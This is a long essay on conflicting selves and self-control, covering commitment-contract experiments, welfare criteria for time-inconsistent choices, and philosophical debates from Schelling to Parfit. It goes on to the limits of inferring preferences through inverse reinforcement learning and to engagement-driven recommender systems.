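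A person who fears that she will skip the gym has a reason to want a contract that penalises skipping, but not one that penalises going, so it is hard to find a self that would want both. Some people may have agreed to a contract because a researcher asked, or because they found it hard to work out what the contract was worth.

Ordinary errors of judgement can lead many people to accept these contracts even when nobody wants to be bound. Suppose that every contract would leave everyone worse off by 1 unit, and that people's estimates of its value are wrong by anything from −5 to +5 units, with every error equally likely. Then 40% will accept a contract for more visits, because their error is large enough to make it look worthwhile, and 40% will accept one for fewer. The real experiment doesn't show that all demand comes from such errors, since half of those who accepted the contract for more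 visits did not accept the one for fewer.

Carrera and colleagues found two further reasons for doubt. Whether people accepted a contract had little connection with how inconsistent they were over time, or thought they were. And when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. In the simplest theory it should have risen, because awareness makes people want to be bound. John's account can explain the fall, since people who understand their weakness may realise that a mild penalty won't work and that a severe one is too risky. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering their contracts left people worse off on balance, and that a simple subsidy for each visit would have achieved the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

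Paying for a restriction is stronger evidence of wanting it than accepting a free one. In an experiment by Frank Schilbach, which John summarises, people could choose to make their payments conditional on passing an alcohol test. Of the participants, 49% chose this when it was free, and 32% still did when it meant giving up money. People can misjudge a price, but politeness does not easily explain why they would give up money for an incentive to stay sober.

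### Restrictions that are easy to undo

Many successful arrangements hardly bind anyone. In Save More Tomorrow, a plan designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, so they give up nothing today and their take-home pay need not fall. Ashraf and colleagues report that participants' saving rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. But employees chose whether to join, so some of the increase may be due to who joined rather than to the plan.

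As Giné and colleagues point out, an employee can undo the plan by filling in a single form. If her short-sighted side controlled her spending, it is unclear why that side would not cancel the plan. She may put off the form because it is unpleasant, just as she used to put off saving. If so, the plan works because of her present bias, and the fact that she stays in it is little evidence of whether she approves of it.

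This problem is greater with automatic enrolment, where people never choose to be bound because the employer signs them up for a pension and leaves them to opt out. The long-run effect also looks smaller than early studies suggested. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the first few years in a job. Workers often change employers, many withdraw their savings when they leave, and many opt out of scheduled contribution increases. Once the researchers allowed for this, automatic enrolment and automatic increases together raised long-run saving by less than 1% of income. A default can keep savings in an account while people aren't thinking about them, but leaving a job forces people to do so.

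Software can offer a commitment device that falls between a locked account and a form. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied limits on phone use in an experiment with 1,933 participants. Some participants were given a function for setting daily time limits on each app, which they usually could not override on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the function, and access to it substantially reduced their social media use (The Hamilton Project, *Digital addiction*, 2026).

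The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They kept using social media less after the payments ended, so habit seems to be part of the problem. Using a model fitted to both results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model, but the finding that the limits reduced phone use does not. People restricted themselves and used their phones less even though they had no relatives to hide their phone time from and no penalty to misjudge.

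A limit of this kind is also better evidence of what people want than a six-month contract, because it stops them from giving in to the impulse to keep scrolling tonight but lets them remove it if they decide, away from the phone, that it was a mistake.

### Choosing to be bound again

When a person first agrees to be bound, the temptation is still distant, and every theory in which preferences reverse predicts that she will favour the larger-later reward. Her agreement therefore shows that she has a far-sighted preference, but not that she stands by it. Her choice after living with the restriction is better evidence of whether she does.

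In the first Philippine experiment, 110 accounts reached their chosen date within the year, and clients left the money locked up for another term in 109 of them. This is weak evidence that they still wanted the commitment, because many of these accounts probably held only the opening 100 pesos, about $2, which is hardly worth a trip to the bank. The six clients who reached a target amount are too few to establish much, but they are a better test because they had saved enough to have something to spend. All six put the money into a new locked account, although some could have earned more interest on a fixed-term deposit.

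John asked her clients whether they wanted to order the same contract again. About two-thirds of those who had completed their plan said yes, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. About 12% of the people who received the original offer accepted it and later asked for another contract. These reorders are the clearest sign in these experiments of people siding with their plans, because the clients knew by then what the contract was like. But the new order was not financially binding, and some of those who didn't reorder may have had nothing left to save for.

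The defaulters' choices are harder to interpret. A client who lost a day's wages and refused a second contract might have decided she would rather have spent the money all along. Or she might still wish she could save, but have learned that this contract doesn't help her. We can't tell from her refusal alone whether she sides with her desire to spend or her desire to save.

The experiments recorded what clients did and what they signed before or afterwards, but not which choice they endorsed at the moment they skipped a deposit or lit a cigarette. If the woman in the running example asks her friend to keep the 60 from her, he learns what she wants a week beforehand. If he refuses her once and she asks him to do the same next time, he learns that she still wants this now that she knows how it feels to be refused. But he doesn't know whether she agrees with that request while she is asking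 for the 60.

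## Whether any of the selves has the right to decide

The friend holding both rewards has to choose between the woman's two requests. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) approached this problem through a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three seamen hold him down while the ship's blacksmith brings a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab knows what the iron is for and begs them to stop. They go ahead, and afterwards he shows no sign of resenting it.

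Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining, thought that people in such situations behave as if two selves took turns in command. He distinguished this from an ordinary change of mood. One hotel guest expects to want to watch a late film and makes sure that his room has a television. Another expects to want the same thing but pays extra for a room without one, because he hopes to frustrate that wish. In the first case, Schelling writes, it is as if a timeless "superself" divided time and money fairly among a person's moods. In the second, he finds no superself. Shefrin and Thaler's planner would be one, so Schelling is denying that people have a planner in the situations that economists invented it to explain.

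Most familiar cases seem easy. If a man who is trying to quit begs for a cigarette, or a drunk man asks for his car keys, a friend who gives in will feel guilty. Schelling first thought Ahab's case was just as easy, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. But he then noticed that if someone hurt a stranger to save Schelling's life, his thanks would not prove the act was right. He also couldn't say whether an hour of extreme pain was worse than losing the years that followed, even if the pain and the years were both his own. He concluded that he was taking sides when he backed the Ahab who wants to live. In *Which side are you on?*, Read (2006) returned to the same question as a problem in the ethics of self-command.

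### The case for the far-sighted self

People who side with the far-sighted self usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. The far-sighted self takes more of the person's life into account.
2. It is not under the pull of an immediate reward.
3. Its preferences are stable.
4. The person endorses it on reflection.
5. So when her selves disagree, other people should treat its verdict as hers.

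In the planner–doer model, the planner takes more of a life into account by definition, since each doer cares about only one period. But in the quasi-hyperbolic model, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the tempted woman considers the same two rewards on the same two days as she did a week before, and only the weights she gives them have changed.

A defender can reply that the earlier weights were fairer, because a week ahead she treated the two days alike. This is a better argument, though it is about impartiality rather than breadth, like the rule that nobody should be judge in her own case. A week ago she favoured her present day just as much as she does now, but the choice between the 60 and the 100 didn't affect that day. The argument therefore supports giving the decision to whichever self has no immediate stake in it, and no self is in that position for every decision.

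Schelling reports another mark of authority, proposed by the philosopher Jon Elster. Typically one self plans ahead and restricts the other's options, while the other thinks only about the current episode. Elster took this as a reason to regard the planning self as the authentic one. Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, replies that the impulsive self can plan too. During the Second World War, some Americans who heard a radio appeal for war bonds telephoned at once to commit themselves before their caution returned. If an employee's disciplined side arranges weekends in the mountains without alcohol, his impulsive side can make them harder to arrange by accepting projects that keep him on call. Because either self can plan, skill at restricting the other is poor evidence of a right to decide, though the impulsive self may still give too little weight to the rest of the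 person's life.

Deciding in advance, free of any immediate pull, has drawbacks as well as advantages. Someone who sets an alarm for six thinks he knows how unpleasant getting up will be, but he is not in bed when he decides. Schelling admits that he writes about the problem only when awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics* (Mitrouchev and Buonomo, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as saying that what people do on impulse may be among the best experiences of their lives, even if they would have decided against it beforehand and regret it later.

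The best reply is that some urges take away a person's ability to understand what will happen to them. Schelling imagines finding a man freezing to death in the woods who is drowsy, no longer feels cold, and refuses to get up. Because the man can't understand what will happen to him, a passer-by should ignore his request to be left alone. The same reasoning applies to extreme panic and some kinds of drunkenness, but not merely because a reward is close. If the woman can correctly state both rewards and the delay while she asks for the 60, her friend cannot point to anything she has failed to understand.

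It is also doubtful that stable preferences give a self the right to decide. A miser's preferences are stable, and a drinker may reliably want whiskey every evening and regret it every morning for thirty years. Still, a preference that lasts through many moods is better evidence of what a person generally values than one that appears in a single mood, and other people can plan around it. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day prefers the 100 until half a day before the 60 is available, whether she is tired, hungry or cheerful. This is good evidence that she generally values the 100 more, but it doesn't show that she values it more today.

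### Endorsing one's own desires

A person's endorsement on reflection comes closest to giving her far-sighted self a right to decide, because it rests on her own judgment rather than on a quality that other people admire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in 1971, when he distinguished first-order desires, which are for things such as a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. His unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to stay off it, and a second-order desire that the desire to stay off it should win. When he takes the drug, he acts against his own will. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad to have it and would try to revive it if it faded, so he doesn't act against his will when he takes the drug.

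Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, and asked what gives it authority over the desire it is about. The addict might also wish he cared less about staying clean, and could have a further desire about that wish. Frankfurt answered that the series ends when a person identifies decisively with a desire and has no interest in questioning it further.

That may end the series at a particular moment, but the woman can be decisive at two different moments. Suppose that on Monday she wants the 100 and wants this desire to prevail. By the following Monday she wants the 60, and has come to think that she always puts off her pleasures and should act on such wishes more often. She has a complete set of desires on each date, but the two sets favor different rewards. Adding a third or fourth level of desire does not help, because the higher desires can change along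 with the lower ones.

If only endorsements made in a calm moment count, or only those that last, then their authority comes from calmness or stability, and the appeal to reflection adds nothing to premises that were already in doubt. Frankfurt's theory is much more useful if her higher-order desires stay the same. If she asks for the 60 while wishing that she didn't want it, she endorses the 100 on both Mondays, and her friend has a good reason to keep the 60 from her.

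Schelling's hardest case is a patient in great distress who pleads at night to be allowed to die, is relieved at midday that nobody took the plea seriously, and pleads again the next night. The night-time self may be overreacting to darkness and exhaustion, or the daytime self may have forgotten how bad the nights are. Schelling suggests that it may be wrong to look for the authentic self, because both can be authentic. He compares them to conjoined twins who live or die together but do not share pain. On this view, anyone who has to answer such a patient must decide what is fair between the two selves.

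### When discipline does the harm

If both selves' interests count, the disciplined self may be the oppressor. Cowen defines the rule-oriented self as the forces in a personality that impose regularity and control, and the impulsive self as those that favour spontaneity. He argues that neither fully considers the other's interests, so either can harm the other. His extreme example is Immanuel Kant, who ordered his servant to wake him at five every morning and never let him sleep longer, however much he pleaded. Kant was proud that in thirty years the servant had never had to wake him twice. The servant did his duty by the sailors' standard, but Cowen sees Kant as dominated by his own rules.

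The rule-oriented self also does not always favor health. At the time of Cowen's article, nearly 80% of people in North Yemen regularly chewed qat, a mildly euphoric and habit-forming leaf. Fewer than half of the heavy users were dissatisfied with the habit or wanted to stop, and most Yemenis were proud of the custom. Cowen suggests that many had chosen it deliberately because life offered few other pleasures. If so, stronger willpower would not reduce their use of qat, though new temptations might.

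Cowen would replace the struggle for command with an effort to coordinate a person's different sides. He points out that theories of management had moved away from command, so even Shefrin and Thaler's comparison with a firm need not favour putting one self in charge. But he judges a balance between the selves by mental health and well-being over a life, and he does not say how to add up the two selves' interests. He also accepts that people who abuse alcohol or hard drugs may need the rule-oriented self to win. He shows that discipline can go too far, but not whether the woman should get the 60 today.

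Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, treats the conflict between present and future selves as symmetrical. He was responding to economists who wanted to tax cigarettes and fatty food because of "internalities", the harms that a person's present self does to her future self. They had modelled these on externalities, such as the harm that a factory's smoke does to its neighbours. Whitman draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that preventing harm to one party harms the other. An airport's noise harms the people living nearby, but limiting flights harms the airport and its passengers. Similarly, letting someone smoke harms her future self, but stopping her harms her present self. Whitman says that if harm to one self were enough to justify a tax, we might also tax weight-loss clinics for the harm they do to present selves.

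He also points out that someone who plans to wait for the 100 but then takes the 60 could become consistent either by always waiting or by always taking the 60. Her inconsistency doesn't show which choice to correct. And if a harm is worth preventing, the self that causes it may not be the one that can prevent it with the least sacrifice. A person might find it easier to exercise next week than to give up a cake today.

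Coase's own advice was to avoid the more serious harm. In the running example, the woman's present self loses 60 if she waits, and tomorrow's self loses 100 if she gives in. If the two days count equally, as they did for her a week ahead, losing the 100 is the more serious harm and the advice favours waiting. But her present self weights today twice as heavily as tomorrow, which makes losing the 60 more serious. Whitman's argument is strongest here, because anyone who compares the harms has to choose a set of weights, and the conflict is about which weights to use.

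Economists sometimes avoid weighing one side against another by asking whether those who gain from a change could compensate those who lose. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, applies this test to selves at different times. Suppose tomorrow's self could give today's self 25 of its 100 units. Today's self would then value waiting at 25 + 0.5 × 75 = 62.5, more than the 60 from not waiting, and tomorrow's self would have 75 instead of nothing. Both would be better off, so the test favours waiting.

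But the compensation is imaginary. If the woman could really bring part of tomorrow's reward forward, she would make this trade herself and nobody would need to stop her. Rasmusen finds that the test can justify banning a vice only for someone who cannot borrow as much as she would like. For such a person, it can justify a ban whether her discounting is hyperbolic or exponential. An exponential discounter who wanted the 60 all along could therefore also fail the test, although she has no inner conflict.

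### Four welfare criteria

A welfare criterion is a rule for saying when a person is better off. Economists have proposed several that could apply to someone whose preferences reverse, and they lead to different conclusions about whether the 60 or the 100 is better for that person.

The long-run criterion sets β to 1 and leaves δ as it is. O'Donoghue and Rabin justify it by imagining an extra period before the first, in which the person has nothing to decide or consume. From that period, β reduces every later reward by the same proportion, so it does not affect how they compare. With δ = 1, the two rewards keep their full values of 100 and 60, so the woman is better off waiting for the 100.

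This verdict is clear, but it treats β as a mistake and δ as a matter of taste, and nothing in the formula supports that distinction. Mitrouchev and Buonomo cite the economist Douglas Bernheim's complaint that phrases such as "present bias" presuppose that a person's well-being equals her exponentially discounted utility. The criterion is also hard to apply to a hyperbolic discounter, because her discount curve has no single term to delete. If k = 1 per day and the 100 came a year after the 60, she would choose the 60 when it was one year away but the 100 when the 60 was two years away. An economist who wanted her long-run view would have to choose how far in advance to measure her preferences.

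Under the multi-self Pareto criterion, one outcome is better than another only if at least one self prefers it and none prefers the other. The criterion doesn't rank the options in the single choice, because last week's self prefers the 100 and today's self prefers the 60. In the endless daily series with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, it ranks always waiting above always taking the 60, because every self prefers always waiting. But it can't rule out taking the 60 today and waiting every day after that, because today's self values that plan at 465 and always waiting at 450.

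This criterion becomes more useful when many selves are involved. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, show that judging by the first self's preferences is consistent with this criterion once the number of selves passes a threshold, which can be as low as three. Suppose the woman has 150 units of money to spend over five years, with β = 0.5, δ = 1 and satisfaction of ln c from spending c. Without commitment, her consistent plan is to spend 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. If her year-1 self could bind her, she would spend 50 and then 25 in each later year. Her year-2 self would have to spend 25 instead of 40, but would still prefer the binding plan, by 8.05 to 8.04, because it too wants more for the years after. The selves in the other years prefer it by wider margins. If she had only three years to plan for, her year-2 self would object, because it would value the binding plan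 at 5.44 and the consistent plan at 5.52.

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying only on unambiguous choices. One option is better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the date or the circumstances. Since the woman chooses the 100 a week ahead and the 60 when it is immediate, neither is better by this rule. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the rule does not rank the 60 against any later reward between 60 and 120. She always waits for more than 120 and never for less than 60. With a β of 0.9, close to the average that experiments find for effort, the unranked range shrinks to between 60 and about 67, so for many people the rule would leave few choices unsettled.

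Bernheim and Rangel also let an economist discard choices that a person made in error, for example because she misunderstood her options. If he discards the woman's choice at the moment of temptation, the 100 is better than the 60, and if he discards her choice a week ahead, the 60 is better. Mitrouchev and Buonomo say that under this method only the fully rational self counts. That description fits the discarding of mistakes better than the basic rule, and it shows how easily an economist can end up judging between the selves when he decides which choices were mistakes.

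Robert Sugden thinks economists should stop looking inside each person for a rational agent with coherent preferences that her psychology distorts. He would ask instead whether institutions give people opportunities to get what they want, even if their wants keep changing. His approach would leave both the 60 and the 100 available, without ranking them, so that the woman can take whichever she wants when the time comes.

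| Criterion | One choice between 60 and 100 | Always waiting or always taking the 60, in an endless series |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run (β = 1) | 100 is better | Waiting is better |
| Multi-self Pareto | No verdict | Waiting is better |
| Unambiguous choice | No verdict | Waiting is better, if she can choose between whole series |
| Opportunity (Sugden) | No ranking, keep both available | No ranking, keep both available |

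Sugden's view is harder to defend when a woman asks in advance for someone to remove the 60. Keeping it available denies her the opportunity to bind herself, which she wants. He can answer that people seldom want this, and the commitment experiments partly support him, since most people refused the contracts. But some people accepted a contract and asked for another.

Schelling found the same difficulty in American law. A weight-loss farm could not legally hold a client who asked to leave, even if she had earlier agreed to be held. A person can always release herself from a promise to herself, because there is no second person to insist on it, as there is with a promise to someone else. Schelling thought that full freedom should include the freedom to give up options, and he imagined laws that would let people declare themselves off limits to bartenders or offer rewards to anyone who caught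 them smoking.

He then listed reasons for caution. The wrong self might act first and use the law to protect its drinking. A smoker who had sworn off cigarettes might learn that she was dying of something else and see no reason to keep abstaining. Employers and judges might demand "voluntary" vows from people in no position to refuse. He recommended careful experiments and expected that finding reasonable rules would take years or generations.

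### Selves as voters

If no self is entitled to decide alone, perhaps they should vote. The mathematician Kenneth May tested a version of this idea in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The three qualities rank them differently:

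| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A | B | C |
| Looks | B | C | A |
| Wealth | C | A | B |

If each quality has one vote, A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. The result is a circle in which no partner beats both of the others. Of the 62 students, 17 made these circular choices, and none chose the reverse circle. Carelessness does not easily explain that pattern, though the choices were hypothetical. The other 45 students had consistent rankings, so most people apparently do something other than count qualities.

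Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of at least three options into one consistent ranking. Arrow required that the rule rank one option above another if everyone prefers it, that the order of two options depend only on how the voters rank those two, and that no single voter always get his way. No rule meets all these conditions when the number of voters is finite. Schelling concluded that some people, for some decisions, resemble a small committee more than the consumer in a textbook. Someone might go further and conclude that a consistent person must have one motive that acts as an inner dictator.

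That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem covers only rules that use rankings and ignore how strongly each voter feels. Cowen notes that an inner dictator is necessary only if we leave out strength of preference. Amartya Sen showed that including it is not enough unless it can be compared across voters. Suppose a student scores A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0 for intelligence, 0, 10 and 3 for looks, and 6, 0 and 10 for wealth. If a point means the same on each scale, the totals are 16, 18 and 13, and she prefers B, then A, then C, an order that none of the three qualities gives by itself.

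It is often reasonable to compare one person's motives in this way. A student can say how much wealth she would give up for a better-looking partner, and her answer gives an exchange rate between two motives she has at the same time. Two people have no shared mind in which to settle such a rate. Selves at different dates are harder to compare than motives at one date, because each self can have a clear exchange rate that differs from the other's. A week ahead, the woman trades the two days' rewards one for one, but at the moment of choice she gives up two units tomorrow for one today. Schelling thought he could no more weigh his own hour of agony against his later years than weigh one man's pain against another's life. He added that people nevertheless make such decisions because they have to, just as they decide who would enjoy a spare concert ticket more.

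Arrow's theorem does not apply to the single choice between the 60 and the 100, since it requires at least three options. With two options, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. The difficulty is deciding who gets a vote. If the hyperbolic discounter had one vote for every hour of the preceding week, the 100 would win by 156 to 12, because she prefers the 60 only in the last twelve hours. If last week's self and today's had one vote each, they would tie. Counting hours favours whichever preference lasts longer, which assumes that a more stable preference has more authority. Mitrouchev and Buonomo add that a majority might consist of short-sighted selves, in which case few economists would accept its verdict. Schelling similarly wondered how many selves who are grateful afterwards it would take to make a quorum.

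### What later selves are owed

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as memory, character and intentions carried forward, which comes in degrees. A woman of twenty has strong links to herself next week and much weaker ones to herself at seventy. Parfit thought she might therefore reasonably care less about the woman of seventy. But if that woman is in some ways like another person, harming her is open to moral criticism. His example is a boy who knows that smoking may cause him great suffering fifty years later but hardly cares, and starts anyway. Parfit held that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

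This gives the boy's older self a serious complaint, but it does not support the woman's steep discounting over a single day. She is almost as closely connected to herself tomorrow as to herself today, so weaker connection can't explain why a one-day delay halves the value of a reward. It also doesn't let her disown last week's request by claiming that a different person made it.

If later selves are like other people, an earlier self also needs a justification for binding them. Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. Parfit suggests that when he does ask, many years later, his wife may reasonably think that only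 the young man could release her from her promise, and that the middle-aged man is no longer him.

Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, would give the older man more power. In her theory, a person's selves at different times have equal moral worth, and each is entitled to act on its own principles. An earlier self must preserve what any later self would need to act at all, such as health, education and basic rights. Later selves have what she calls a "right to an open present", adapted from Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. A girl who wants to become a professional athlete may train hard for it, but she should also get enough education to change course. If her core principles later change, she can veto the plans she inherited from her earlier self. Viganò's theory therefore allows the nobleman to abandon his younger self's plan, though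 it does not settle what his wife should do about her promise or what he owes the peasants.

The right to an open present rules out choices that would cripple a later self, and it explains well what is wrong with the boy's smoking. It gives much less guidance on choosing between the 60 and the 100, because the woman can still act on her principles after either choice. Her veto may not apply either, because it belongs to a self whose core principles have changed, and wanting a reward more because it is close is not obviously a change of principle.

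Mitrouchev and Buonomo think economists should settle what makes someone the same person over time before asking which of her preferences has authority, and they find no consensus among philosophers on the first question. That question matters in the nobleman's case, because his wife's duty may depend on whether he is still the man she made her promise to. It matters much less when the two selves are only a week apart. Under nearly any plausible theory of identity, the woman who asked for the 100 and the woman asking for the 60 are the same person, and her friend must still choose between her two requests.

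## Inferring what a conflicted person wants from what they do

The friend holding the two rewards has at least heard both of the woman's requests, but a video service choosing what to play her next usually has only a record of what she watched. Computer scientists have developed methods to infer a person's preferences from such records. Most of these researchers began by assuming that the person has one stable set of preferences and acts on it fairly well.

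The main family of methods is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error which actions score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two uses that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had in mind for it in 2000: helping to model how people and animals learn, and giving a machine a reward function to act on. A reward function is often much shorter than a list of what someone did in every situation.

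Nobody behaves perfectly, so these methods usually allow for noise. They assume that the probability of an action is proportional to

e^(α × value of the action)

where α (alpha) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she almost always takes the best one.

### Three viewers with one record

Suppose a woman can go to bed at eleven every night or watch television for another hour. Watching gives her some pleasure at once and leaves her tired the next day. Three different kinds of viewer could all end up watching every night. The enthusiast loves late-night television and thinks it is worth the tiredness. The naive viewer intends every night to stop but doesn't. The sophisticated viewer would also like to stop, but she knows she won't, has no way to lock the app, and has given up trying.

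| Viewer | β | Pleasure tonight | Tiredness tomorrow | Net value at eleven o'clock | Net value if both days count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 1 | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| Naive | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | +1 | −4 |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | +1 | −4 |

With α = 1, each of them watches on about 73% of nights. A system that initially assigns the three equal probabilities will still do so after a thousand nights, because the record is equally probable under all three descriptions. A system that assumes β = 1 will infer that she gains from watching and may start the next episode automatically. That helps the enthusiast but leaves each of the other two 4 units a night worse off, judged by the standard they would apply in advance.

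Allowing for random mistakes does not help us infer what a conflicted person wants, because their mistakes consistently go in the same direction. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) make the same point about someone who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

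### Inferring preferences and discounting together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman responded by including the inconsistency in their model. Their program compares many possible agents, which differ in their utilities, beliefs, noise level and hyperbolic discount rate k, and in whether they are naive, sophisticated or do not discount at all. All values within set limits start out equally likely. The program then calculates how probable the observed actions would be for each agent and uses Bayes' rule to update that agent's probability.

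In their example, Alice sets off for lunch by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop just before she gets there. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to another branch of the shop, which was closer to where she started. If she had steadily preferred the café, she would have kept walking.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain the whole route. Suppose a doughnut is worth 60 and a meal at the café 100, with k = 1 per step. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five, so their discounted values are 60/4 = 15 and 100/6, or about 16.7, and she heads for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth 60 and the café, one step further on, is worth 50, so she buys the doughnut. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Unlike the viewing record,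 each route includes a stretch that makes little sense unless the walker wanted to reach the café.

In another test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated her visit to the café as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split.

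Two further experiments suggest that people need some background before they attribute a choice to temptation. People who had already watched the agent make two trips that suggested a preference for the café rated temptation as the best explanation of a route like Alice's. Those who saw the route without this history were more likely to say that the agent didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the second one better.

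The figure of 0.59 is the probability that the café has the higher utility before discounting. Evans and colleagues therefore treat the discount as something that keeps her from acting on her preferences, much as the long-run welfare criterion does when it sets β to 1. Her route is no evidence that steep discounting is a mistake, though it may be good evidence that she discounts steeply.

### The limit on separating preference from error

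Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that every method of this kind needs some such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skill and all her biases. If π (pi) is what she does in every situation, then

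p(R) = π

An observer can learn a person's policy π by watching, but has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

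When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. The late-night viewer might want nothing and just behave as she does. She might be rewarded at each moment for doing whatever she does. Or she might hate everything she does and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. In general, a planner that maximises a reward R and one that minimises −R produce the same behaviour, and the two programs are about equally long, so an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether a person likes television or hates it.

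They also claim, without proving it, that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. Their best argument is that a realistic account of human bias must include many details, such as how much seeing an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what it is normal to want and which mistakes are common, and they call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. Assuming that people are broadly competent would rule out absurd explanations, such as that the viewer hates everything she does, but it would not distinguish the enthusiast from the naive viewer, since both are ordinary people. This second ambiguity is more serious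 for anyone studying inner conflict.

Knowing how a person reaches a decision might help an observer infer what they want. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker either to win money from Bob or to flatter him by letting him win, and the call is the same in both cases. If the observer could see that she was calculating the odds from her cards and calling when they favoured her, the better guess would be that she wanted the money. But the observer would have to know which of her mental processes represented the cards, and a brain scan would not show this.

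### What has followed

Armstrong and Mindermann were hopeful about methods that start by assuming noisy rationality and then adapt the planner to fit a person's systematic errors. A more modest approach keeps the standard formula and estimates the noise level from the data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests this on simulated people who are short-sighted or too optimistic. Estimating the noise level can make a system more cautious about behaviour that looks erratic, but the estimate would be the same for all three viewers.

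*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers naive agents, sophisticated agents and resolute agents, who stick to their original plans. For each type, even unlimited data generally leave too much uncertainty about the reward function to work out what the person should do under a different form of discounting. A helper would need to work that out to act on the person's long-run preferences.

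For example, suppose the system somehow knows that the viewer's β is 0.5. A pleasure of 6 and a tiredness of 10 fit her record, because 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1. But a pleasure of 1.5 and a tiredness of 1 fit it equally well. In the first case she loses 4 a night by her long-run standard, and in the second she gains 0.5.

More knowledge from outside the record can remove some of this uncertainty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that an observer can identify the reward function exactly if he learns, from something other than her choices, that some way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every situation.

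In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out how to get what they want. They prove that some methods of inferring a learner's preferences will work if her behaviour improves in the right way, and that in other cases no method can. These results help with a newcomer who doesn't yet know which programmes she enjoys, but less with the naive viewer, who makes the same mistake every night and may never improve.

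### How more engagement can leave the user worse off

The difficulty has practical consequences when a company uses people's behaviour to decide what to offer them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it because he thinks she loves crisps, while she is hoping he will take the bowl away. The paper assumes that the company wants its users to be happy, to show that good intentions do not prevent this mistake.

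In their model, a user has an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2, and she consumes items one after another. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. There is also a probability p that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If v is the average value of an item while system 2 is interested, and W is what she could gain by doing something else instead, then on average

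items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she consumes after she would rather have left. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the platform might see the following:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| More interesting | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
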